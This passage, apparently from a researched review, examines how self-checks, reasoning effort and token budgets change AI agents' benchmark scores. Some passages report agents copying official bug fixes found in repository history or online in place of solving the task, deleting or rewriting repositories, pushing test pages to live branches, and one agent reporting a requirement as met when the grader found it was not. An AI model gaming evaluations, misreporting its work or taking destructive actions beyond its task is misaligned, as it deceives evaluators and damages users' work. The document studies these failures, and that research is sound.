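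With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model, accuracy on all 165 GAIA questions rose from about 52% to 60% after four rounds of feedback, then fell to about 59% by the tenth. The largest gain was 12 points on web questions and under 3 points on the rest. Accuracy peaked early because later rounds corrected fewer and fewer wrong answers but kept making correct answers wrong. With GPT-4.1, the largest overall gain was 3 points.

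The peak scores slightly overstate the method's gains, because a developer has to choose the number of rounds beforehand. On xbench-DeepSearch, a Chinese search benchmark, accuracy rose from 41% to 47% after two rounds, fell back to 41% after three, and ended at 44%. On BrowseComp, it rose from 5% to 10% and ended at 9%. Wan and colleagues don't compare these gains with independent retries that use the same amount of compute, or say how many tokens the feedback used. In the data they used to build the rubric, the agent's runs averaged 8.2 million tokens, so every retry takes a lot of compute.

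### Choosing among finished runs

Agents do less well when they have to pick the best of several finished runs. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, built General AgentBench from 496 search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks, and gave ten models the same large set of tools for every task. Going from one run to four increased the chance that at least one would succeed by about half on average. But when models chose a run by comparing runs in pairs or by voting, their success rate was consistently lower than the chance that at least one run had succeeded. In some cases their choices got worse as the number of runs grew.

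Li and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge the runs, and it generally scored lower than the models judging their own. They suggest that models understand their own reasoning better because it is familiar. This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that models gained most from a checker from another model family. But Li and colleagues' score counted only runs that were correct, so a judge that approved everything would have got a perfect score. GPT-5 may have scored lower because it was stricter, not because it was a worse judge.

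The search checkers probably did better partly because they could look for evidence that these judges lacked, but training can make up for some of the missing evidence. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a model trained to predict the test report for a bug fix without running the tests. Using this model to choose among eight attempts raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%, compared with 59.4% and 59.6% for two earlier trained checkers. The model also uses the context in which the fix will be evaluated, which may include information an agent wouldn't have in ordinary use.

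A checker can also choose between actions before the agent takes any of them. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), a small terminal agent called TMAX-9B proposed several actions at each step and GPT-5.6 Sol picked one. The agent succeeded on 64.6% of its runs with four proposals per step and 68.0% with eight. Because GPT-5.6 Sol is a far stronger model, these results show that TMAX-9B proposed good actions, but not that it could have recognised them itself.

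### Checks that test the wrong thing

New evidence helps only if it bears on what the task requires. In one experiment, agents built the same application, a shared board for team meetings, 90 times from one detailed specification. Giving them a tool for testing the application in a browser raised the cost by 42–68% without improving its functions or its reliability. The most common defect was in packaging the application to run in a container, which failed on the first try in 44% of runs. Clicking through the interface would not necessarily reveal that. The tool didn't help with faults in the interface either, perhaps because the strongest models already scored close to full marks. (Raising the reasoning effort helped much more.)

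Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem in agents that had responded to a reminder. DeepSeek V4-Flash had to speed up a database query. It checked that the new query returned the same results, but missed the requirement on running time. Kimi-K2.7-Code had to fix a document's layout by replacing words. It confirmed that the document compiled, but overlooked that some of its replacements weren't allowed. Both agents failed their tasks even though they had run real tests and got accurate results.

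A check can also enforce a requirement that doesn't exist. *VerifierBench* traces 16 faulty checking programs to this cause. One, for a banking task, had a list of permitted tool calls that left out a harmless lookup the task allowed, so it rejected all nine correct solutions it was tested on. Another used keywords to count a customer's office items. Headphones weren't on its list, so it counted two items instead of three and also rejected nine correct solutions. An agent that trusted such a program would keep changing work that was already correct.

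Sometimes the task description leaves out a requirement. One bug report for the Django web framework concerned how to label compressed files ending in ".Z", but it didn't name the encoding. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 assumed the name was "Z", and a test based on the same assumption would have passed. In *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), agents first searched the code and wrote a fuller specification, including how to reproduce the fault and how to tell that it was gone. The system then wrote a fix, tested it, and revised the specification if the tests failed. For the Django bug, the new specification contained the correct label, and the fix worked.

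Kuang and colleagues report that their system resolved 17.4% more issues on average than five other methods, across three benchmarks and two models. The system changes the search, the specification and the number of attempts as well as the check, so we can't tell from this figure how much the better-aimed tests contributed. Rewriting requirements can also change their meaning. In one of Zhao and colleagues' search questions, an author had been nominated twice for a writing award. Gemini rewrote this as one nomination for each of two awards, then checked answers against that different condition.

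### Room to repair

Finding an error helps little if the agent has no time left to fix it. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks involved cancelling programs that run side by side. The reviewer correctly reported that GLM-5.2's code didn't finish cleaning up after a cancellation, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent completed a repair.

They tested the effect of timing by triggering two of the self-checks earlier, while the agent still had time to act on them. The gain from asking the agent to recheck its work rose from 4.1 to 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench, and on SWE-bench Verified a loss of 0.3 points became a gain of 4.1. The gain from rejecting the work rose from 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and from 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified. All four results improved, although the smallest improvement is well within the noise.

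Making agents work longer doesn't guarantee that they will fix their mistakes. Li and colleagues kept agents working past the point where they would have stopped, until they had filled a set amount of context. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and agents failed some tasks with more context that they had solved with less. Each amount of context needed a new run, so some of those reversals were due to chance. Feedback from GPT-5 raised the scores, especially on coding tasks, but they still eventually levelled off or fell.

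Checks can also damage the work directly. Another of Zhang and colleagues' tasks was to set up a code repository that publishes each branch to a website. Qwen3.7-Max, told to verify its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test. That removed the publishing script, and the model's attempt to rebuild everything failed. Kimi-K2.7-Code, asked to recheck its work, published test pages to the live branches and left them there. Both models had passed the task without the added check. The failures came from how the agents tested their work, not from wrong conclusions about it, and both agents could have avoided them by testing on a copy.

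## Experiments that vary reasoning effort and token budgets

Raising the reasoning effort or token budget, unlike adding a check, lets the agent decide how to use the extra work. Either change can raise success rates considerably, but the measured gain also depends on which answer the experimenter counts. On one benchmark, much of the gain came from agents looking up the solution.

### Budgets far above the usual limits

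The main evidence on token budgets comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers tested three successive versions each of Claude Opus and GPT-5 on five benchmarks. They kept reasoning effort high and let each run use up to 30 million tokens. When a run's record passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary so the agent could continue.

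After each answer, the scaffold prompted the model to refine it or try a different approach. In half of the runs, the scaffold confirmed only that the answer was saved. In the other half, the model got oracle feedback, and the run stopped at the first right answer. A run also stopped if the model repeated the same answer, normally three times in a row, or ran out of tokens. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

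| Benchmark | Usual limit → limit tested (tokens) | Gain from the larger limit | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | +11.7 points | +5.3 | +7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | +11.9 | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million → 10 million | +1.3 | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | +0.3 | +12.7 | +16.0 |
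| HealthBench (hard subset) | 16,000 → 10 million | +0.3 | +12.7 | +15.7 |

The gains in the table overlap, so they shouldn't be added. The gain from the larger limit counts solutions that arrived after the usual limit, averaged over both conditions. The gains from resubmitting count solutions that arrived after the first submission, at any point in the run. On HealthBench, a few answers presumably fit within the usual limit, which would explain why resubmitting helped and a larger limit didn't.

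The two large gains from bigger budgets are uncertain. The stated uncertainty on each is almost as large as the gain, and the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems, so each problem changes the score by more than eight points. On the software benchmarks, the usual limits were already high, and most agents stopped before reaching the new ones. Without feedback, 92% of SWE-Bench Pro runs ended because the model kept repeating its answer. On Terminal-Bench, however, about a third of the runs without feedback used all 10 million tokens.

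Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. The models got about 24% of the questions right at first, both with and without feedback. The share of runs that contained a right answer rose to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. The feedback gave no hint about what was wrong, and McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the models couldn't work through the options. Feedback probably helped mainly by stopping them from settling on a wrong answer. Without it, 98% of the runs ended in repetition. On SWE-Bench Pro, feedback had a smaller but statistically significant effect, and on the other three benchmarks it made no clear difference.

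### Best, first or last answer

These scores count a run as correct if any of its submissions was right. That is fair with oracle feedback, because the agent knows which submission to keep, but without feedback it doesn't know. Suppose a model answers 12, then 15, then 12 again, and the right answer is 15. The run succeeds if the best submission is scored, but fails if the first or last is.

Scoring the first submission removes all of the gain from resubmitting, which was 5 to 13 points without feedback. Scoring the last submission shows whether reconsidering improved the agent's answer. McFadyen and colleagues report the direction of this change but not its size. With this scoring, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept right answers once they had found them, so the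 last submission was as good as the best. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

The SWE-Bench Pro result gives a rough estimate of the correction and corruption rates for an agent that reconsiders its work without feedback. About 53% of first submissions were right, and about 66% of runs reached a right answer. If no run later replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the correction rate was about 27% and the corruption rate was close to zero, far better than in most experiments without tools. These agents could run code between submissions, while the models answering HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam had no tools.

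That also changes how to interpret the 8.3-point gain from a larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam without feedback. The model had no tools, so it used the extra tokens for more reasoning and more guesses, and the grader picked out the right guess. A user who had to choose one answer would have gained less.

### Why the institute's blog post reports larger gains

AISI's blog post about this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks.

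Most of the discrepancy comes from the token budget used as the starting point. Terminal-Bench's time limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues converted this range into roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain from the top of it, while the post measures from near the bottom. Both results can hold if agents solve many tasks between 1 and 7 million tokens and few after that. The median time limit is only 15 minutes, so the post's starting point is probably closer to normal practice for a typical Terminal-Bench task.

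The post doesn't say whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. The models ended up solving about two-thirds of the tasks on each benchmark, so a relative increase of 25% would be about 13 points, which is still a substantial gain.

A fixed token limit lowers performance most on long tasks. AISI compared its own hacking exercises with software tasks from METR, a research organisation. Agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, and millions on tasks that take an hour. One exercise simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the best recent models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. However, these agents had an unusually clear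 signal, because the scaffold notified them when they had succeeded.

Newer models generally benefited more from large token budgets. They solved harder tasks and did so more consistently, but they didn't always use fewer tokens on the tasks they solved. On Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, they tended to gain less from resubmitting because their first submission was right more often.

### One long run or ten shorter ones

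A developer with 10 million tokens to use on a task could split them into ten separate runs of 1 million each instead of using them all in one run. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the effect by cutting their recorded runs short. For the same total budget, ten runs had a higher chance of at least one success than a single run on every benchmark. The chance rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it rose by only 3 percentage points, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum. With smaller budgets, each of the ten runs stopped before it had made useful progress.

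Like any pass@k score, this favours separate runs because it assumes a perfect choice among them. On HealthBench, where the chance rose from 50% to 78%, the judge model's scores were also noisy, and the best of ten noisy scores tends to be too high even if the errors are as often negative as positive.

The advantage of separate runs also shrank with newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did better with one long run than with ten short ones. So a recent agent working on a task with many dependent steps may do better by continuing its run than by starting again, unless it has already settled on an answer.

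### Scores at higher reasoning effort

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied reasoning effort for eight models on four benchmarks. More effort usually improved scores on mathematics and science questions that need no tools. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 76% to 97% on the AIME mathematics competition and from 82% to 90% on GPQA.

Results for agents were less consistent. The table shows the share of tasks solved at each model's lowest and highest reasoning levels, excluding the setting that turns reasoning off. Each agent ran once on each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

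| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro, original | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% → 71% | 39% → 84% | 48% → 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% → 74% | 57% → 73% | 50% → 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% → 82% | 61% → 77% | 59% → 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% → 75% | 55% → 80% | 57% → 50% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72% → 72% | 66% → 70% | 55% → 43% |
| Inkling | 31% → 37% | 18% → 66% | 25% → 55% |
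| Kimi K3 | 78% → 73% | 66% → 93% | 55% → 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56% → 70% | 59% → 84% | 55% → 73% |

SWE-Bench Pro's containers can include the project's full history, so an agent can find the commit that fixed the bug and copy it. Sun and colleagues made a corrected version by removing the history and limiting network access to a list of sites for installing packages. Higher effort raised the average score by 26 points on the original version but only 8 on the corrected one. The results for single models are noisy because there were only 44 tasks with one run each, but all eight models scored lower on the corrected version at their highest effort.

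GPT-5.6 Sol read the commit containing the fix on 16% of the original tasks at low effort and on 75% at "xhigh", the second-highest level and the highest that Sun and colleagues tested for it. In one case at xhigh, it wrote its own fix, then searched the history and found the official one. It overwrote its file with the official version, ran the official tests and confirmed that the two files were identical. With reasoning turned off, the same model had solved that task by itself for a fifth of the cost. On the corrected version, it still tried to find answers online on 68% of the tasks at xhigh, but the network restrictions blocked the attempts.

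An agent that compares its work with the official fix is making a grounded and very accurate check, but a new bug has no official fix. McFadyen and colleagues don't describe a similar correction to SWE-Bench Pro, so some of the successes behind their 27% correction rate may also be copies.

### Tasks solved only at lower effort

Sun and colleagues found that models often failed tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, gaining five and losing eight. All eight models failed some tasks at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest.

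Much of this looks like ordinary variation between runs. By Wang's rule of thumb from the discussion of chance, two runs of a model that solves about 84% of 89 tasks would differ on roughly 12 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's runs differed on 13. If effort made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time.

Sun and colleagues also looked at DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four published runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run succeeded at the lower level and all four failed at the higher one. Losses still occurred between every pair of neighbouring levels for all five models they examined. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 when effort increased from high to xhigh.

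This stricter rule doesn't exclude chance either. A task with a 25% chance of success in each run, at both effort levels, would count as lost 22% of the time. Sun and colleagues say that the losses occur at rates comparable to chance, though they show no calculation. They don't claim that higher effort made any particular task harder. Their evidence supports the more modest conclusion that a single run at high effort may fail on a task that a single run at lower effort would have solved.

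### What the extra effort costs

To measure wasted spending, Sun and colleagues compared costs on the tasks that a model had solved at every effort level. The most expensive level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, but most increases were much smaller. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench, xhigh cost 2.5 and 3 times as much as low, respectively. Extra effort couldn't raise success on tasks the model already solved at every level, so these ratios measure how much a user overpays on easy tasks and leave out any benefit on hard ones.

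On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, but only part of the increase came from longer reasoning. The number of calls to the model also rose, from 15 to 28. Because each call resends the record, charges for reading text rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

For the same reason, turning reasoning off can cost more than setting it to low. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna always solved, it made 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. The model apparently took more steps to compensate for the lack of reasoning.

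### More checking and more searching

Higher effort also led agents to check their work more. Sun and colleagues had a model label the steps in a sample of trajectories, then counted the steps that planned a check, ran one or compared a result with what the agent expected. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at their highest level, both on tasks they passed at both levels and on those they failed at both. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both levels, but only from 4.3 to 5.5 on those it failed at both.

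Sun and colleagues conclude that the additional checks need not change the outcome. That is true, but the comparison can't show how often the checks did change it, because it covers only tasks that had the same outcome at both effort levels. It excludes any task where a check at high effort caught an error and turned a failure into a success.

In two of their examples, extra checks did not prevent errors. In a task about designing a DNA insertion, GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but according to the grader it did not. The low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive data from a code repository. At maximum effort it checked more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that it should have kept.

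Extra effort can also go into trying every possibility. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so the agents had to learn what each tool did by using it. In one version, seven of the names rotated among their tools in a cycle after each task. An agent that had recorded which name ran which tool could find the tool it needed by calling that tool's old name, then the old name of whichever tool ran instead, and so on until the right one ran. This takes at most six extra calls.

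The agents mostly searched instead of using deduction. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all its sequences of five tasks with and without the swaps, but the swaps raised its average from 116 actions to 194. If it had known all the tools beforehand, tracing the cycles would have added about 17 actions. Higher reasoning effort raised completion rates because the agents searched more exhaustively, not because they used deduction, and they used many more tokens. This is still an improvement for a user who can afford the extra tokens, but the improvement will run out sooner on tasks with too many possibilities to try.

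### A preregistered trial on hard bugs

In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026), who work at the company PointFive, tested reasoning effort on tasks that left agents room to improve. They chose 25 tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose official fixes changed at least two files and 40 lines. Two models attempted each task at three effort levels in the same scaffold, Claude Code. Weinberger and Hozez registered their main comparison before seeing the results.

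| Model | Low effort | High effort | Xhigh effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5: tasks solved | 12 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5: cost per solved task | $1.76 | $2.32 | $3.00 |
| Claude Opus 5: tasks solved | 17 of 25 | 18 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5: cost per solved task | $0.75 | $1.89 | $3.62 |

At high effort, Sonnet solved seven tasks that it had failed at low effort, and it failed none that it had solved at low effort. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time. Each additional solved task cost about $3.30. Opus solved one more task at high effort than at low, at a cost of about $21. Neither model did better at xhigh than at high, although xhigh cost more.

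The evidence for Sonnet's gain is good but not conclusive. In the main registered comparison, between low and xhigh effort, Sonnet gained six tasks and lost one, which wasn't statistically significant. When Weinberger and Hozez repeated the runs, only three of the six gains reappeared. In all three, the low-effort agent had made only part of a change that needed to cover several modules. Extra effort could plausibly help with such changes, since the agent has to find all the code they affect.

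Higher effort also caused some failures. All six runs that timed out and all four that submitted no change were at high or xhigh effort. In one of Opus's losses at xhigh, the agent edited more code than the task required and broke tests that had been passing.

In another experiment, both models solved all eight smaller tasks at low effort, so more effort could not add successes. Maximum effort raised the cost per success by 1.5 to 2.8 times and resulted in one fewer success.

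Prompting models to think more had a similar result. On 24 small coding tasks, an instruction to compare several approaches made models write 2.4 to 7.4 times as much reasoning, while their success rate went from 96.5% to 95.2%. An instruction to be absolutely certain mostly added checks after the tests had passed, and one model reran a passing test suite six times. Because success rates were so high, the experiment could have detected only gains of about three percentage points or more.

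Before the trial on hard bugs, Weinberger and Hozez checked that the effort setting worked. Sonnet wrote about 5,000 tokens at low effort and 35,000 at xhigh. But higher settings didn't reliably produce more text from the seven open-weight models they ran through the provider Together AI. Sun and colleagues used the same provider for most of their open-weight runs, and Inkling's scores show that the setting had an effect in some of those runs. Still, a developer who sees no benefit from higher effort should first check that the setting makes the model generate more tokens.

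### Starting low and escalating

If high effort helps only on some tasks, it makes sense to use it only on those. Sun and colleagues first asked models to pick their own effort level after reading the task, but this did not consistently work better than choosing levels at random.

They then considered a simple policy of running the agent at its lowest reasoning level and, if it fails, starting again at the highest. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% with fixed xhigh effort to 88.6% and lowered the cost by 17%. Kimi K3 went from 73.0% with fixed maximum effort to 84.3% and cost 30% less. All eight models solved more tasks than at fixed top effort, but only four cost less, and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 88% more.

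The improvement in success is less impressive than it sounds because the policy gets two attempts and a true signal of failure after the first, while the fixed setting gets one attempt and no signal. Sun and colleagues calculated the improvement from existing runs, counting a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run had solved it, so the total can't be lower than the high-effort total alone.

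The comparison on DeepSWE is fairer because every policy gets a second attempt after a true failure. The table gives success rates and average costs per task. For GLM-5.2, the columns show its lowest reasoning level, which is called "high", and its maximum.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then highest | Highest, then highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
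| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) |

With the same number of attempts and the same feedback, every model solves more tasks when it starts at the highest effort level. Starting low saves money, but how much that matters depends on the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, using the highest level for both attempts would cost about $73 per additional success, so starting low is sensible. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it would cost about 87 cents per additional success, and starting low usually wastes the first attempt because Luna solves almost nothing at low effort.

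The policy also depends on knowing whether the first attempt actually failed, and most users don't have that information. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol detected only half of its low-effort failures on Terminal-Bench and never flagged a success as a failure. It would then get about half of the gain from the second attempt and succeed about 83% of the time, the same as with fixed xhigh effort.

Weinberger and Hozez simulated a version without a true failure signal, in which the agent moved to higher effort when its run showed signs of difficulty. On their 25 hard tasks, the agent did so about two-thirds of the time. For Sonnet, the results were about the same as always using xhigh, and for Opus they were worse than always using low. So the savings in the other study seem to depend heavily on the quality of the signal.

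### Earlier evidence of overthinking

Before these studies, researchers had warned that more reasoning could do harm. Sun and colleagues cite Cuadron and colleagues (2025) on overthinking in software agents, as well as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a shared system for evaluating agents, where higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. McFadyen and colleagues cite Gema and colleagues (2025) as evidence that longer trajectories can hurt performance.

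The newer models mostly do better with more reasoning effort. Of the eight models Sun and colleagues tested, six scored higher on Terminal-Bench at their highest reasoning level than at their lowest, and five did so on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-6 Sol also scored higher on everyday tasks at max effort. However, this isn't a clean comparison between old and new models, because the benchmarks and scaffolds differ from those of the Leaderboard.

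Higher reasoning effort still sometimes lowers scores. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 solved three fewer tasks at its highest reasoning level than at its lowest, and GLM-5.2 solved five fewer. Inkling scored 43% on Terminal-Bench with reasoning turned off, higher than at any other setting. Any one of these results could be due to chance, but in several cases the best score came at the second-highest setting, and the highest setting still cost more.

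## What records of agent runs show about checks and failures

A researcher can use the record of an agent's run to tell whether the agent missed an error when it checked its work or found the error but couldn't fix it. A change in success rate doesn't distinguish between these two failures. The researcher also needs to know whether the work was right when the agent checked it.

### Grading the first complete solution

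Luo and colleagues found this out by rebuilding and grading each agent's first complete solution, as in the Coq example. Ten models each attempted the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times, all in the same scaffold. Three judge models read each trajectory without seeing the final grade, marked the tool call that completed the agent's first solution, and noted whether the agent's first round of checks exposed an error. Replaying the commands up to that call gave a valid grade 98% of the time.

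Applying the average rates to 1,000 first solutions gives this table:

| First solution | Agent's check exposes an error | Agent's check exposes no error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (681) | 418 detected errors | 263 missed errors |
| Right (319) | 31 false alarms | 288 correct passes |

(Fewer than 1% of checks gave no usable result. The table counts them in the column the rates leave over, which barely affects the totals.)

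The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions, but the checks exposed only 61% of the wrong ones, and the agents repaired 49% of the errors exposed. Accuracy rose 25.4 percentage points, from 31.9% for first solutions to 57.3% for final ones. The agents' work after the first solution therefore corrected at least 37% of the wrong first solutions, and more if it also made some right ones wrong.

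The detection rate covers only the first round of checks. Multiplying each agent's rates together shows that repairs of errors detected in that round account for about 18.5 of the 25.4 points. Most of the rest presumably came from errors that the agents missed at first and found later, so they probably detected more than 61% over a whole run. The repair rate may count unrepaired errors that the agent never noticed, because the judges treated an error as detected if it was visible in the output, even if the agent overlooked it.

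The judges also made mistakes. Their labels were 77–87% accurate on 20 trajectories that people had reviewed. All three chose exactly the same boundary for the first solution in 74% of trajectories, and a majority vote settled most of the others. If the judges marked a solution as complete too early, unfinished work would count as an error and finishing it as a repair, which would exaggerate the gain.

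### Why a passed check is weak evidence

Of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks, only about 52% were right. The reason is the one given earlier for hard tasks: passing a check means less when the agent is usually wrong. Bayes' rule gives the exact share:

share of passed solutions that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With an initial accuracy (p) of 0.319 and pass rates of 0.903 for right solutions (a) and 0.386 for wrong ones (b), a passed solution has a 0.288/0.551, or 52%, chance of being right, which is still a verifier gain of about 20 points. If the agent's first solutions were right 80% of the time, the same check would raise that chance to 90%.

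Initial accuracy can matter more than the quality of the check. The small model Qwen3.5-9B caught 70% of its errors, while GPT-5.5 caught only 50%. Yet only 30% of the solutions that passed Qwen's checks were right, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5, because Qwen's first solutions were right 12% of the time and GPT-5.5's 49%. GPT-5.5 may have caught a smaller share of its errors because they were harder to detect, rather than because its tests were worse.

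The judges also counted a narrow check, such as confirming that a file existed, as a pass if nothing else went wrong. The 52% therefore describes the checks agents chose to run, and a more demanding test could be much more reliable.

### The correlation between repair and success

Across the ten agents, the share of detected errors that an agent repaired has a correlation of 0.98 with its final accuracy. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that recovery is important, but part of the correlation comes from how final accuracy is calculated. As in the formula for one added step, it equals initial accuracy plus repairs minus damage, so an agent that repairs more errors will score higher unless something else offsets it. General ability also raises both numbers. In the published results, initial accuracy also has a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy, although the grader measured it before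 the agents had checked their finished work. The detection rate has a correlation of about −0.92 with final accuracy, but this doesn't mean that noticing errors makes agents fail. With only ten agents, such correlations can't show how much a given agent would improve if it got better at repairing errors.

### Teaching a model to check its own solutions

A training experiment by Luo and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Developers often train a small "student" model on complete successful runs by a stronger "teacher". Those runs contain checks of the teacher's work, but the student makes different mistakes. Luo and colleagues instead let the student finish a solution first. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then took over in the same environment, with instructions to check the solution, repair any fault and check again. The researchers kept the runs that passed the grader, deleted the instructions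 from the record, and trained the student only on the teacher's part.

They compared this with training on complete teacher runs, using the same tasks and the same number of examples, about 7,500 per model. The table gives success rates averaged over three evaluation runs:

| Student | Benchmark | Before training | Trained on complete teacher runs | Trained on the teacher's checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
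| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

All the training tasks were terminal tasks, so SWE-bench Verified tests whether the skill transfers to other kinds of tasks. Training on complete runs lowered scores there considerably, while the new method lowered one model's score slightly and raised the other two models' scores.

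Better checking can't account for the whole improvement. On average, the accuracy of first solutions rose by 5.5 points, and the gain after the first solution grew by 7.2 points. The students weren't directly trained to write first solutions, and Luo and colleagues leave open why these improved. The teacher's part contained both checks and repairs, so the students may have learned to fix errors better without becoming much better at finding them.

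The evidence that student models learn best from their own mistakes is modest. In a smaller experiment, Qwen3.5-9B scored 33.3% when it wrote the first solutions itself, 31.5% and 31.8% when two larger Qwen models wrote them, and 29.2% when the teacher model did, but scores varied by one to five points between evaluation runs.

On tasks that every version solved, the trained models also used between 0.3% and 22% fewer tokens in total. They generated 2.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens as before training, but they took fewer turns, so the scaffold had to resend the record less often.

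### Where failed runs go wrong

Luo and colleagues' method starts at the first complete solution, but many runs go wrong long before that. Error-mode analysis sorts failed runs by what went wrong and where, then counts each kind. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs by seven models in three scaffolds. Annotators looked for the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16). The median run length was 27 steps.

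In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It wrote every page in the wrong folder and got no error until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository. One command to print the current folder would have exposed the mistake at the start, but checking the finished pages might not have.

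In 58% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common single cause was acting on an unverified assumption, at 31%, and neglecting a stated requirement caused 15%. The agent lacked the necessary knowledge or skill in 33% of failed runs, and an outside obstacle caused the other failures, apart from a few that fitted no category. The models in these runs are older and solved only 19–45% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold, so the proportions may differ for current agents.

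A wrong assumption can also cause the final check to miss a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to set up a shared folder and saw a message that "sudo", a program that runs commands with administrator rights, was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder and eventually made one in its own home directory, which was the wrong location. At the end, it checked the access rules on that folder and correctly found them all in place.

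Some of the most striking results depend on hindsight. Zhao and colleagues define the point of no recovery as the point after which no recovery occurred. They report that after this point, 28% of failed runs consisted mainly of checks that could not change the outcome, but the definition guarantees that any such check was ineffective. They also report that 92% of successful runs responded to an error message before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Successful runs never reached that point, so they had more time to respond. Responding to errors probably does help, but this comparison exaggerates how much.

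A test of early warning avoids some of this problem. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs and asked whether each had already passed the point of no recovery. The model recognised 18% of the runs that had when it was given only the task's name, and 29% when it was also given the main requirements. For runs in which the agent had neglected a requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. A checker that reads only the agent's actions will miss many errors that it could find by comparing those actions with the task.

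### How far people and judge models agree on the cause

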